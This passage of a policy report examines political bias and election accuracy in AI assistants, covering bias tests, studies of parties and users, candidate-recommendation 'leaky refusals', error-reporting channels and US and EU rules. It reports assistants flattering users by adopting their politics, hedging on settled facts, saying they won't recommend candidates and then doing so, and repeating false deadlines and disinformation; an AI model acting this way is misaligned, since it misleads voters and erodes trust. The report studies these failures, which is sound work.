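The first two columns measure different things. Anthropic tested whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask for help, and the survey tested which way a model leans when the question is neutral. A model that writes a fierce, one-sided essay for whoever asks is even-handed by Anthropic's measure, although neither reader learns what the other side thinks. This difference helps explain why Grok could score 96 percent on Anthropic's test while American readers saw it as the most left-leaning model.

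The comparison between companies is less fair than it looks in the table, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with the system prompts from their consumer products, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. This could explain some of GPT-5's six-point deficit to Opus 4.1, though Gemini also had no system prompt and scored highest.

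Anthropic checked its grader by having other models score some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the models are consistent, but two models can miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. The two graders differed most about Llama 4, so its 66 percent is the least certain score in the table.

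Results changed little in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. These are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly measure further progress. In May, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the model's performance on bias and integrity as comparable to Opus 4.8's. It also introduces a multi-turn election test, on which Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor.

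OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on October 20, calls the company a leader in political bias evaluations and refers to the test from a year earlier, but it gives no score for any newer model.

### Treating parties alike

The American tests mostly contrast left with right, which is of limited use to a voter choosing among seven or eight parties. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested how well models explain the positions of 15 parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They took the positions from Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, two widely used questionnaires that match voters with parties. For each question, they gave the model a passage on the party's position, which they removed or altered in some versions.

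The models were Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three smaller models answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it invented a claim, praised the party's stance or expressed doubt, and the majority answer counted. The researchers then scored each reply on whether it was faithful to the passage, impartial in its wording, and as certain as the evidence allowed. The table gives the average scores for Germany.

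| What the model received | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| A clear passage on the party's position | 97 |
| The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97 |
| The position of the ideologically farthest opposing party in its place | Within 1 point of 97 |
| No passage on the position | 86 |
| A vague version of the passage | 85 |
| The passage and a conflicting one from the ideologically closest opposing party | 80 |

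Across all conditions, Claude scored 91.8 percent, GPT 91.3 and Qwen 86.6. Peters and colleagues combined the conditions with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) because a low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average. With scores as close together as those in the table, the difference is less than half a point. A voter who asks about a party with a vague manifesto is therefore likely to get a worse answer than an overall score of around 91 percent suggests.

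The models also toned down the parties' language in every condition. GPT did this most, and its score on this measure fell 17 points when the researchers swapped in an opposing party's position, compared with 9 points for Claude. This problem is hard to see in the impartiality score of 98 percent, because softened language is only one of its five components. A model could soften one reply in ten, pass everything else, and still score 98 percent.

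If a party promises to smash the landlords' lobby and the assistant reports that the party favours stronger tenant protections, the voter learns the topic but not how far the party means to go. An extreme party described this way could gain or lose votes, since it would look more respectable to moderates but duller to its own supporters. American survey participants might well rate the softened version as fairer, but it misrepresents the party by the standard that Peters and colleagues use.

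Some of the failures changed when the researchers replaced a party's name with a label such as "Party A" or asked for the answer in English. Peters and colleagues take this as a sign that models fill gaps with prior associations with a party. The experiment doesn't estimate how often voters encounter such answers, because the researchers supplied the evidence instead of having the models search for it.

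### Treating users alike

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) kept the question constant and varied the user's political identity. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. The experiment ran 7,500 conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, an average of 250 for each system on each topic. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about the topic, pressed twice for a direct answer, and then asked the system to guess the user's ideology.

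Timoneda describes a system's behaviour as a policy, written

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

Here e is whether the system takes a position, s is the position it takes, and τ is what a reply conveys when it takes none. All three can depend on the user's political identity, u, and the topic, t. If changing u changes none of them, the system treats users of all political identities alike on that topic.

The systems behaved very differently on abortion. GPT gave every user a position that matched their own. Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but it didn't adopt the conservatives' views. Grok agreed with conservative users and gave liberals centrist replies. All six systems accommodated users on pineapple pizza, which suggests that their restraint on abortion comes from how developers built them and not from an inability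 to state a preference.

Timoneda counts a reply that sets out the arguments without choosing a side as a refusal. Many readers would call that a good answer, so Gemma's blanket refusal may be less unhelpful than it sounds. The behaviour attributed to GPT is harder to defend because, although it treats both sides equally, OpenAI's own test counts a model's personal political opinions as bias. OpenAI reported good results on that test. Both findings can be true, because the test doesn't have users reveal their politics over several turns and then insist on an answer.

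The Grok results show that a single bias score can miss a change. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the system stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but kept accommodating conservatives, while its average position stayed flat. Grok was also the only system whose accommodation spread to a subject the user hadn't mentioned. After a conversation about abortion, it adjusted its answers on gun control.

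Timoneda, citing earlier research, attributes this kind of accommodation to training on human preferences, but a system prompt or a filter could produce the same behaviour.

### When fairness means hedging

An assistant trained to minimise the slant that readers perceive could easily do so by hedging. In the survey experiment, models instructed to be neutral used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. Hedging suits a question about the death penalty, but on a settled fact it gives readers a false picture of the evidence.

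In a 2024 test by Angwin and colleagues, Claude answered a question about voter fraud in Georgia by saying that reasonable people could disagree. Georgia officials had counted the state's 2020 presidential votes three times, once by hand, and found no fraud that could have changed the result. A reader who believed the election had been stolen would probably have found Claude's answer fairer than a plain "no". In February 2024, Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes had, and left it to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer.

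The perceived-slant survey can't show how readers would rate this kind of hedging, because its questions were mainly about values. Hall told Harrison that readers might see bias in the tone of an assistant that says it will just give them the facts, and that the team planned to test questions with clear answers. If he is right, a reward based on perceived fairness would penalise correct answers on the subjects where people most need them.

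Anthropic's test has a milder version of the same weakness. It rewards a model for giving similarly strong evidence for both sides, and some of its prompts are requests for research that supports a claim. Where the evidence favours one side, honest answers to the paired prompts should differ in strength. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but the paired test doesn't score it. Peters and colleagues penalise doubt when the evidence is clear, but only on questions about a party's position.

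Current assistants seem to do better than Claude's Georgia answer suggests. In Timoneda's experiment, five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. The election audits of 2026 also found that models usually refute familiar fraud claims. As far as is publicly known, none of these systems was trained mainly on readers' perception of slant, so these results are weak evidence of how a system trained that way would behave.

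In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall accepts that neutrality and truth differ, and says that an assistant should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He still wants the public to judge slant. He argues that contested value questions have no ground truth, so somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, and if the public doesn't, the company that sells the assistant or a group of experts will. He compares developers' tests to students grading their own exams. His team also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings, which weakens the argument that automated graders are a cheap substitute for readers.

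There is also a practical argument for Hall's position. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warning participants that the chatbot was biased against their party made its corrections less effective. An accurate answer that looks partisan may therefore do little for the people who most need correcting. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to the investment firm a16z crypto on unrelated matters.

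Hall's case is convincing for questions about values, because no developer or panel of experts has a better claim than the public to say which account of the abortion debate is fair. But readers' ratings aren't a fully independent check, because researchers choose the questions and the sample. Somebody must also decide which questions are about values and which are about facts, and readers who dispute the facts will dispute that decision too. He proposes that developers publish when a model defaults to neutrality, when it asserts a conclusion, and how they tested both. If a developer classified Georgia's vote count as a matter of opinion, outsiders could then challenge that decision before an assistant told voters the same thing.

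### Asking whom to vote for

Balance is hardest to define when a voter asks an assistant to choose a candidate for her. In its test of five chatbots, described earlier, NPR asked about New York's races for governor, attorney general, comptroller and the state legislature. The reporters posed as a liberal in Brooklyn concerned about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

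Every chatbot declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, such as the most left-leaning candidates on abortion. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI produced lists for the liberal and the conservative, but Gemini did not. Claude named one candidate per race, although it had just said it wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for. Tim Chambers, whose firm ran the IFPG audit, calls these "leaky refusals".

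A pair of lists like this would probably do well on Anthropic's test. It also doesn't clearly break Anthropic's rule against unsolicited political opinions, because the voter asked. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that chatbots should explain where candidates stand but never recommend one.

The list can be defended as a service because the voter supplied the values. The question of which candidate is furthest left on abortion is close to factual. Without the list, a person who lacks time to read five platforms may guess, follow a party label or skip the smaller races. Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer have offered this kind of matching to millions of voters, and few people regard them as propaganda.

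But those questionnaires have safeguards that a chat lacks. They use official party positions, compiled with the parties' involvement, and put the same statements to everyone. Newer tools such as wahl.chat replace the fixed questionnaire with generated explanations, and the Dutch data protection authority has separately tested general chatbots as voting advisers. A chatbot that turns "I care about abortion" into one name per race sets the weight of that issue against everything else the voter cares about, and doesn't show her the candidates it left out. This may hardly matter in a general election between one Democrat and one Republican, but in a primary, or among eight Dutch parties, the choice of issues can determine which one she is matched with.

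The information behind the match can also favour one side. Campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to repeat, and Ahmed warns that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". IFPG found that chatbots cited less trustworthy sites when users asked about attacks on a candidate. A voter could therefore state her views accurately and still get a list that depends partly on which campaign was better at writing pages for chatbots.

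An assistant could provide most of the service with less steering by showing every candidate in the race, giving each one's sourced position on the issues the voter named, and asking what else matters to her before ranking anyone. That answer would take longer to read, and NPR's fictional voters had said they were in a hurry. Real voters in a hurry would presumably give the quick list a good rating.

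## How reports of errors reach developers

Developers can learn that an answer was wrong in ways other than ratings. In Forum AI's autumn study, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the deadline for requesting a mail ballot in Pennsylvania. AFP reports that the real deadline was a week earlier, so a voter who believed the answer could have asked for a ballot too late. The table traces how that error would be reported through five channels. It is a rough guide, because developers publish little about how they handle reports.

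| Channel | What it carries | Who sees it | Does the sender hear back? | Can anyone verify a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | A rating, the conversation, perhaps a comment | Training systems, sometimes reviewers | Not normally | Only by asking again |
| Written report | The wrong date, the right one and a link | Support or legal staff | Sometimes | Only by asking again |
| Audit | Many questions, answers and checked answers | The developer and the public | Often only through the press | Yes, by repeating the test |
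| Press enquiry | A few failed questions | The press office, then product staff | Usually, with a statement | Yes, for those questions |
| Election office | The official rule | Whoever the office can reach | No guarantee | Only by asking again |

### What a thumbs-down carries

In 2025 OpenAI said on its help pages that when a user rated an answer, it might train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic said that it stored the whole conversation and separated it from the user's ID before using it. Google said on its Gemini privacy page that it kept chats seen by human reviewers, along with related feedback, for up to three years. A developer therefore receives the wrong date along with the thumbs-down, but somebody has to read the conversation and know Pennsylvania's rules to notice the error. Once the ID has been removed, the developer presumably can't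 write back to the voter.

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers about voting, and 59,000 of them could mislead a voter. That is 5.9 percent, the rate NPR reports from IFPG's October audit. Suppose also that users rate 1 percent of these answers, and that nine in ten raters miss the error and give a thumbs-up, while the rest give a thumbs-down. These answers then get 531 thumbs-up and 59 thumbs-down. If the developer uses thumbs data as a reward in training, as OpenAI did in April 2025, most of the ratings on these answers reward the model for giving them.

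The 59 would also be hard to find. The other 941,000 answers would collect 9,410 ratings. If only 5 percent of those were thumbs-down, because the answer was too long or didn't name a candidate, that would add about 470. Someone reading all the thumbs-down answers would find a misleading one about one time in nine.

Only the 5.9 percent figure was measured. Users of Meta AI gave about one heart per thousand messages, and at that rate the misleading answers would collect about 53 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down. Voters may also be warier than the example assumes. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey cited by AFP, only 40 percent of Americans trusted AI tools on when, where and how to vote. But distrust changes the ratings only if people check answers before rating them.

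The most important assumption is probably that all users rate equally often. If users who notice the error are ten times as likely to rate the answer, the thumbs-down rise to 590 and narrowly outnumber the thumbs-up. That is plausible, since noticing a mistake about an election is a good reason to rate an answer. Even then, the developer would know that people disliked the answer, but not which date was wrong.

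### Complaints in writing

A written report can include the false statement, the correction and a link to evidence. The search engine DuckDuckGo asks users to flag bad AI summaries and says it fixes them "continuously", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how many of the flagged summaries it fixes.

One complaint to Google is unusually well documented because it led to a lawsuit, though most of the details therefore come from one side. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing over allegedly false statements by Google's AI products, including accusations of sexual assault. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes his suit's claim that Google "sat back and did nothing". The suit also claims that one employee emailed him to say she had tried to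 help but couldn't, and had submitted her resignation. A Delaware court has allowed the case to proceed, according to OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), but that doesn't establish that his account is true. A voter given a wrong ballot deadline couldn't sue for defamation, because the error damages nobody's reputation.

Google pays people to check its AI Overviews. *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?* (Bansal, 2025) describes how contracted raters draw random cases from a queue, check the answers for accuracy, and then meet to agree on their verdicts, sometimes for days. One rater had seen the model get things wrong 25 percent of the time, but this is a worker's impression, not an error rate for Google Search. If the queue is random, a rater would see the Pennsylvania answer only by chance, unless Google also adds users' complaints to the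 queue. Bansal says it is unclear how Google handles breaking news.

### Audits and press enquiries

An audit of several models can suggest where an error comes from. In Arizona, none of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested got more than 70 percent of the voter questions right, and the researchers suspect that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find. In Ohio, the best model scored 83 percent and the worst 30, which suggests that some models were better at using the available information. An election office may be able to make information easier to find on its website, but only a developer can improve how a model uses it.

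Auditors often learn about a developer's response from the news. Microsoft told NPR that it had "made improvements" to how Copilot answers election questions but did not say what they were. Anthropic questioned IFPG's use of the API.

Repeating an audit can verify a fix, but one repeat isn't enough because an assistant may answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives the wrong deadline half the time, a single retest has a 50 percent chance of missing the error. Five retests would reduce that chance to about 3 percent. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model, state and language, so a later correct answer to one of their questions would be weak evidence of a fix.

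A press enquiry contains fewer examples than an audit but seems more likely to get a quick response. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and tested them on six chatbots and several search engines. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time, but Microsoft Bing's AI summaries failed to refute them more than half the time. After NPR shared the questions Bing had failed with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

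Anyone can check that fix by typing in the same question, but it may not work when a user words the question differently. The fix also removes the answer instead of correcting it, much as Google did when it switched to lists of links. Google told NPR that some of its responses had already changed, and objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures had given useful context and links. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson conceded after an earlier NewsGuard enquiry that one AI Overview had "violated our policies".

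### Who corrected the Talarico answers

On October 20, 2026, an X account about a month old first posted a video in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, of sexual assault. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that the video had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours. According to Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026), the real former student told a fact-checking site that Talarico had never abused him, and X suspended the account. Researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation. Copies were still circulating a week later.

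According to Lawfare, NewsGuard tests assistants while news is breaking, often posing as an ordinary voter. In this case Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation, but they were citing fact-checks when AFP tested them later. Google said afterwards that its systems had soon picked up newer reporting, which resolved the problem. Microsoft said that Copilot had identified the claim as fabricated once more information was available.

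Both companies describe a change in what their tools could find, but neither said it had changed how its assistant treats a serious accusation that has no reliable source. The assistants could have given AFP better answers without any repair, because journalists had published the truth by then. AFP took the difference as a sign of how inconsistent chatbots can be. That is also possible, since neither test can separate chance from a change in sources.

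A developer could settle the matter by saving the pages its assistant found on the first day and asking the question again using only those pages. If the assistant still repeated the accusation, the correction would have come from the fact-checkers, not the developer. Outsiders usually don't have those pages, but they can run a rougher test with a new rumour. Within days, a second video, probably from the same network, made false claims about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. Asking the same tools about Brown before the fact-checks appeared would have been a fair test of whether they had become less likely to repeat false claims.

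Relying on better sources is a reasonable strategy. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. But AI answers don't always reflect published corrections. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes a viral video that was said to show asylum seekers arriving in Dover but apparently showed a beach in Goa. Full Fact had debunked the claim, yet Google's overview of a still from the video placed the crowd on Dover Beach. Google argued that the overviews were not the source of the problem.

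Blocking a bad source can also fail. In March 2025, Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, but then began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* (2025). In 2024 the network published 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. That is an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim, so a developer who removes them one site at a time will probably miss some.

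Some errors can't be fixed at the source. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited pages. Most of these merely lacked a citation, but the model had made some up.

### Corrections from election offices

An election office knows the official rule and often controls the web page where an assistant should find it. In August 2024, five states sent Elon Musk an open letter urging him to fix X's chatbot, Grok, after it shared misinformation about the presidential election, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). Later that month, Grok visibly began directing people with election questions to Vote.gov. A county clerk who writes privately about one wrong deadline would probably get less attention.

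De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to periodically ask AI tools common voter questions, log the errors and report them through developers' feedback channels. They also advise removing old pages and outdated PDFs from official websites. Cleaning up the website seems more dependable than reporting errors, because the office doesn't need a developer's cooperation and the correction can reach every assistant that searches the site.

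Updating a web page won't help if the assistant doesn't search or if it relies on an older page elsewhere. Early in 2026, Arizona moved its primary to July 21, but in June Meta's assistant still gave the date as August 4.

Many of the errors in the audit came from specific sources that somebody could correct. De la Fuente and colleagues ask developers to set up clearer channels for election officials and researchers to report errors. A correction from the office that runs the election arguably deserves faster review than an anonymous complaint, though the developer would need to confirm who sent it.

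### Promises for the midterms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies before the midterms on how their chatbots should handle election questions. NPR reports that Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not. Meta's midterm policy doesn't mention the Meta AI chatbot.

OpenAI's policy describes ChatGPT as "designed to avoid behavior that would manipulate a user". Anthropic accepts "a responsibility to make sure the answers they get are accurate and balanced", and Google's policy focuses on helping voters find reliable information and protecting its platforms from abuse. These are mostly statements of intent, which voters can't easily check.

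Referrals to reliable sources are easier to check. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about election fraud, Grok and GPT-5.5 sent users to reliable sources more than 90 percent of the time in both English and Spanish. Meta's assistant did so 42 percent of the time in English and 40 percent in Spanish. Grok had no published midterm policy, so a product without one doesn't necessarily behave badly. A policy is still useful because it lets outsiders compare a product's answers with what the developer promised.

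Anthropic and OpenAI also have partnerships with the nonprofit Democracy Works. These partnerships may help with questions about deadlines and registration. But de la Fuente and colleagues point out that such partnerships concentrate on major national elections. They do less for primaries, local races and off-year elections, which also get less news coverage for an assistant to draw on.

### Access for researchers and a proposal for reporting flaws

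Outside researchers can report only the errors they can find, and some products are hard to test. Without a suitable API, de la Fuente and colleagues had to type 400 questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. They used a VPN to make their computer appear to be in each state. They also reset the chatbot's memory after every question, but couldn't be sure that the reset worked fully, so earlier questions may have influenced later answers.

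Even with good API access, researchers don't see users' ratings or how many voters received a particular answer. They could tell Google that the Pennsylvania deadline was wrong, but not how many people had read it. De la Fuente and colleagues want policymakers to encourage developers to share data for independent evaluations, including evaluations of election risks. Users' privacy is a serious obstacle, but a developer could publish counts of common questions and known errors without releasing any chats.

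Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They borrowed from computer security, where researchers have established ways of reporting vulnerabilities to software companies. Their proposal has three parts:

- a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them
- disclosure programmes at developers that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers who act in good faith from legal action
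- shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects

A standard form could have recorded the model version, time, question and answer for the Pennsylvania error, so that Google's staff could try to reproduce it. The shared infrastructure would have suited the Talarico case, where three products from two companies repeated the same falsehood. NewsGuard could have filed one report for both companies, and other developers could have checked their own assistants before anyone asked.

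But wrong answers are far more common than security holes and more open to dispute. A developer that invited reports of every factual error could receive more than it could read, and partisans might report accurate answers they disliked. Starting with election procedures would limit the number of reports, and an official source can settle most disputes about a deadline.

Developers seem to have made little use of the proposal for election answers. More than a year after it, de la Fuente and colleagues were still asking developers for clear reporting channels. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect cases from many developers, but an entry doesn't oblige anyone to reply or correct an answer.

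## What public bodies can require

When Gemini gave the wrong ballot deadline for Pennsylvania, nobody who reported the error could force Google to correct it. Some public bodies do have legal power over assistants or the companies that make them. Their ability to improve civic answers depends on whether they can test the answers, see how developers use ratings and engagement in training, hear complaints, and compel changes.

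The table applies these questions to five instruments. US procurement rules cover models that federal agencies buy. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and its AI Act includes rules for the general-purpose models behind assistants. The Dutch data protection authority enforces privacy law. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce consumer protection law in the United States.

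| Instrument | Test answers? | See how ratings and engagement are used? | Hear complaints? | Compel a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement rules | Yes, but they lean on vendors' own tests | Agencies may ask about post-training | From agency staff | Only in what the government buys |
| DSA, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Yes, through audits and investigations | Yes, the Commission can demand explanations | Yes, about breaches of the law | Yes, for systemic risks |
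| AI Act, for general-purpose models | Yes, to check compliance or study systemic risks | Yes, through technical documentation | Mainly from companies that build on the model | Yes, for breaches or serious systemic risks |
| Dutch data protection authority | Yes, as any outsider can | Where training uses personal data | About personal data | On personal data |
| State attorneys general and the FTC | Yes, as any outsider can | By legal demand in an investigation | Yes | For unfair or deceptive conduct |

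### The US government as a customer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

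That December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the principles into contract requirements. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback on answers that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough for this feedback. Agencies also had until March 11, 2026, to set up their own process for staff to report such answers. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to reply to complaints made through either channel or to publish their outcomes.

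An agency that wants more detail may ask what the vendor did in post-training that affects factual accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling conflicting sources, and how the vendor tested for bias. Under the first question, it could ask whether the vendor trains on thumbs-up ratings, but the memorandum doesn't mention ratings or engagement as training signals, so officials would have to think of this themselves. A reseller may not know the answer.

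Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and can wait until they are about to extend them. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for neutrality. Different tests can rank the same model very differently, as they did with Grok, so a vendor that chooses its own test can probably find one that its model passes.

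An agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. This could be an effective threat to a company with large federal contracts. But the rules cover only what federal agencies buy, so they would apply to a chatbot on a federal website but not to the ChatGPT app on a voter's phone. They also don't apply to county election offices, which aren't federal agencies. The order gives the public no rights enforceable in court, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

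The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has been drafting a stricter standard clause. The first draft would have let the government test a system for bias and truthfulness at any time, without disclosing its methods, and suspend use of a system that failed, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates that draft to March 6 and a revision to June 17. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised clause requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, and it caps what the vendor would owe for removal.

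### Who decides what is neutral

The government defends these rules as ordinary purchasing standards. In the order, Trump accepts that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but argues that it shouldn't buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. One of his examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Any customer may insist that a product give true answers, and an official who relies on a model to summarise research has good reason to want the truth-seeking principle.

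The neutrality principle is also less strict in practice than the order's title suggests. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and the order directs the budget office to leave vendors room to take different approaches.

Critics object that a government would be defining neutrality for systems that describe its own policies. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Suppose an analyst at the Department of Labor asks a model for the evidence on racial discrimination in hiring. Researchers who send employers matched job applications have repeatedly found that those with names associated with Black Americans get fewer replies. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to report those findings, but a colleague could flag the answer as ideological. A vendor might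 make the model's answers vaguer to avoid risking a valuable contract.

The budget office omitted the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle. GSA's first draft again named DEI as an "ideological dogma", according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations welcomed several changes in the revised draft but asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" requirements for unbiased AI.

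The rules could also influence assistants that the government doesn't buy. At the signing, Trump urged all American companies to "join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Running one model for everyone is cheaper than maintaining a separate one for federal customers, so a developer might adjust the version that voters use to suit the government, even though no law requires this.

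### ChatGPT as a search engine in the EU

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a prompt. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold.

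The extra duties that come with ChatGPT's designation begin in January 2027. The designation is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* showed no further action on ChatGPT, and the Commission had not yet published the designation decision. Google Search and Bing have had the same status since April 2023, so the AI answers inside them should fall under the same duties. Claude, Perplexity and the separate Gemini app are not on the list.

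Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves, not "the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two. They argue that even if the designation covers only search, the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

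ChatGPT sometimes answers without searching, and the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues found that answers without citations were usually incomplete. On Stan's reading, the law would not cover many of the answers most likely to mislead a voter.

### What the election duties would demand

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large services to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, algorithms and use. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". OpenAI must make this assessment at least once a year, and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit.

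It is unclear whether a new reward signal would count as such a function. If it did, OpenAI would have to assess the effects on elections of an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 before releasing it.

The law doesn't prescribe what the assessment should measure. A useful one would probably report error rates on voting questions in each EU language, compare answers with and without web search, and check whether users give wrong answers as many thumbs-up as right ones. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) include recommendations that generative AI base its election answers on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and cite those sources accurately, but they don't impose an accuracy standard.

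The civil-society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed earlier assessments by other companies and found very little data on whether the companies' countermeasures worked. If OpenAI reported the same way, it could list its referrals to election authorities without showing how many voters got the right date.

Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025), allows the Commission to order a very large service to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on what a company chooses to report. If that power covers the chat function, the Commission could ask OpenAI how much weight it gives thumbs-up ratings, and what happened to factual accuracy when the weight changed. The Commission has the best chance of getting a full answer of the bodies in the table. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its global annual turnover for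 breaking the rules.

Independent researchers whom regulators have vetted can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI might cover ratings of election answers. Unvetted researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is of limited use for studying an assistant because most conversations are private.

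OpenAI will also have to cover advertising in its assessment. A few weeks before the designation, it announced that companies could advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. The assessment could cover whether advertising income gives OpenAI a reason to train for longer or more frequent conversations, though the law doesn't mention this incentive explicitly.

People can complain to their national regulator that a service has broken the DSA. A French voter who got a wrong registration deadline could complain, but a single wrong answer isn't itself a violation. She would have to show, with evidence from many other conversations, that OpenAI had failed to assess or reduce a wider risk.

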